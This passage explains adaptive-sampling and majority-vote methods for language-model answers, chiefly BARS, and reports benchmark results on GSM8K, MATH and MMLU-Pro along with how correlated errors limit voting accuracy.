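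*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the system refuse a question. It treats the answers as independent draws with fixed probabilities and tries to identify the answer the model gives most often, which may not be the winner of a particular vote. If a model answers A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent, B wins about 35 per cent of votes with 15 calls. A rule that returns A when B would have won changes the result of the vote but correctly identifies the model's most common answer.

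BARS samples until the gap between the two leading answers is clear, then waits for a run of equal answers before stopping. If the gap is still unclear after a set number of calls, it checks whether the remaining budget is likely to be enough and refuses if not.

Liu and colleagues tested BARS on 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with 16 stored answers to each question. On GSM8K, BARS used 22.3 per cent fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and gave no answer to 15 questions. It got 93.8 per cent of the rest right, while the full vote of 16 got 88.8 per cent of all 80 right. On MATH, it gave no answer to half the questions and got 82.5 per cent of the rest right, while the full vote got 73.8 per cent of all 80 right.

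The full vote would have been right on 10 of the 15 GSM8K questions and 26 of the 40 MATH questions that BARS refused. On the questions BARS answered, the full vote got 61 of 65 and 33 of 40 right, the same scores as BARS. The higher accuracy of BARS therefore came entirely from leaving out harder questions. That can still be useful if a person or a stronger model handles the refusals.

One version of BARS has a proven error limit, but it needs about 2,000 samples to certify a gap of 40 percentage points, so the tests with 16 answers used a version without that guarantee. On the same questions, ESC with runs of four matched the full vote's accuracy with an average of 6.3 samples on GSM8K and 8.7 on MATH. A simplified MARS that counted only finished answers needed 4.3 and 7.7. Each set had 80 questions, so the tests could easily have missed rare changes.

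### A locked answer can be wrong

A lock guarantees only that the full vote would return the same answer. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the full vote was right 831 times out of 2,000, so the exact rule preserved 1,169 wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that BARS has the same limit, because it identifies a wrong majority with as much statistical confidence as a correct one.

Whether voting finds the correct answer depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. Li and Li calculate an example in which each call is right 30 per cent of the time, wrong 60 per cent and unusable 10 per cent, and the correct answer loses ties. A vote among 16 calls is right 7.4 per cent of the time if every wrong call gives the same answer, and 88.7 per cent if the wrong calls are spread evenly over 32 answers.

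More calls do not help if the most common answer is wrong. When the budget for Llama-3-70B on MATH rose from 16 calls to 1,024, the correct answer appeared at least once in 95 per cent of votes, up from 80 per cent, but it still won in about 60 per cent.

Varying the question between calls can help by spreading out the mistakes. Li and Li asked a model to sort 16 words. Shuffling the words before each call raised the vote's accuracy from 57 to 79 per cent, although single calls were about as accurate as before. But shuffling brought no detectable gain on 768 new MMLU-Pro questions.

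Another remedy is to discard answers that cannot be right, such as a sorted list with a word missing. This has to happen before the lock test, and it can delay the lock. Suppose nine calls give the same impossible answer and the next seven give the correct one. If the impossible answers are kept, the vote locks on them at the ninth call. If they are discarded, those calls count as abstentions, and the vote locks on the correct answer at the thirteenth.
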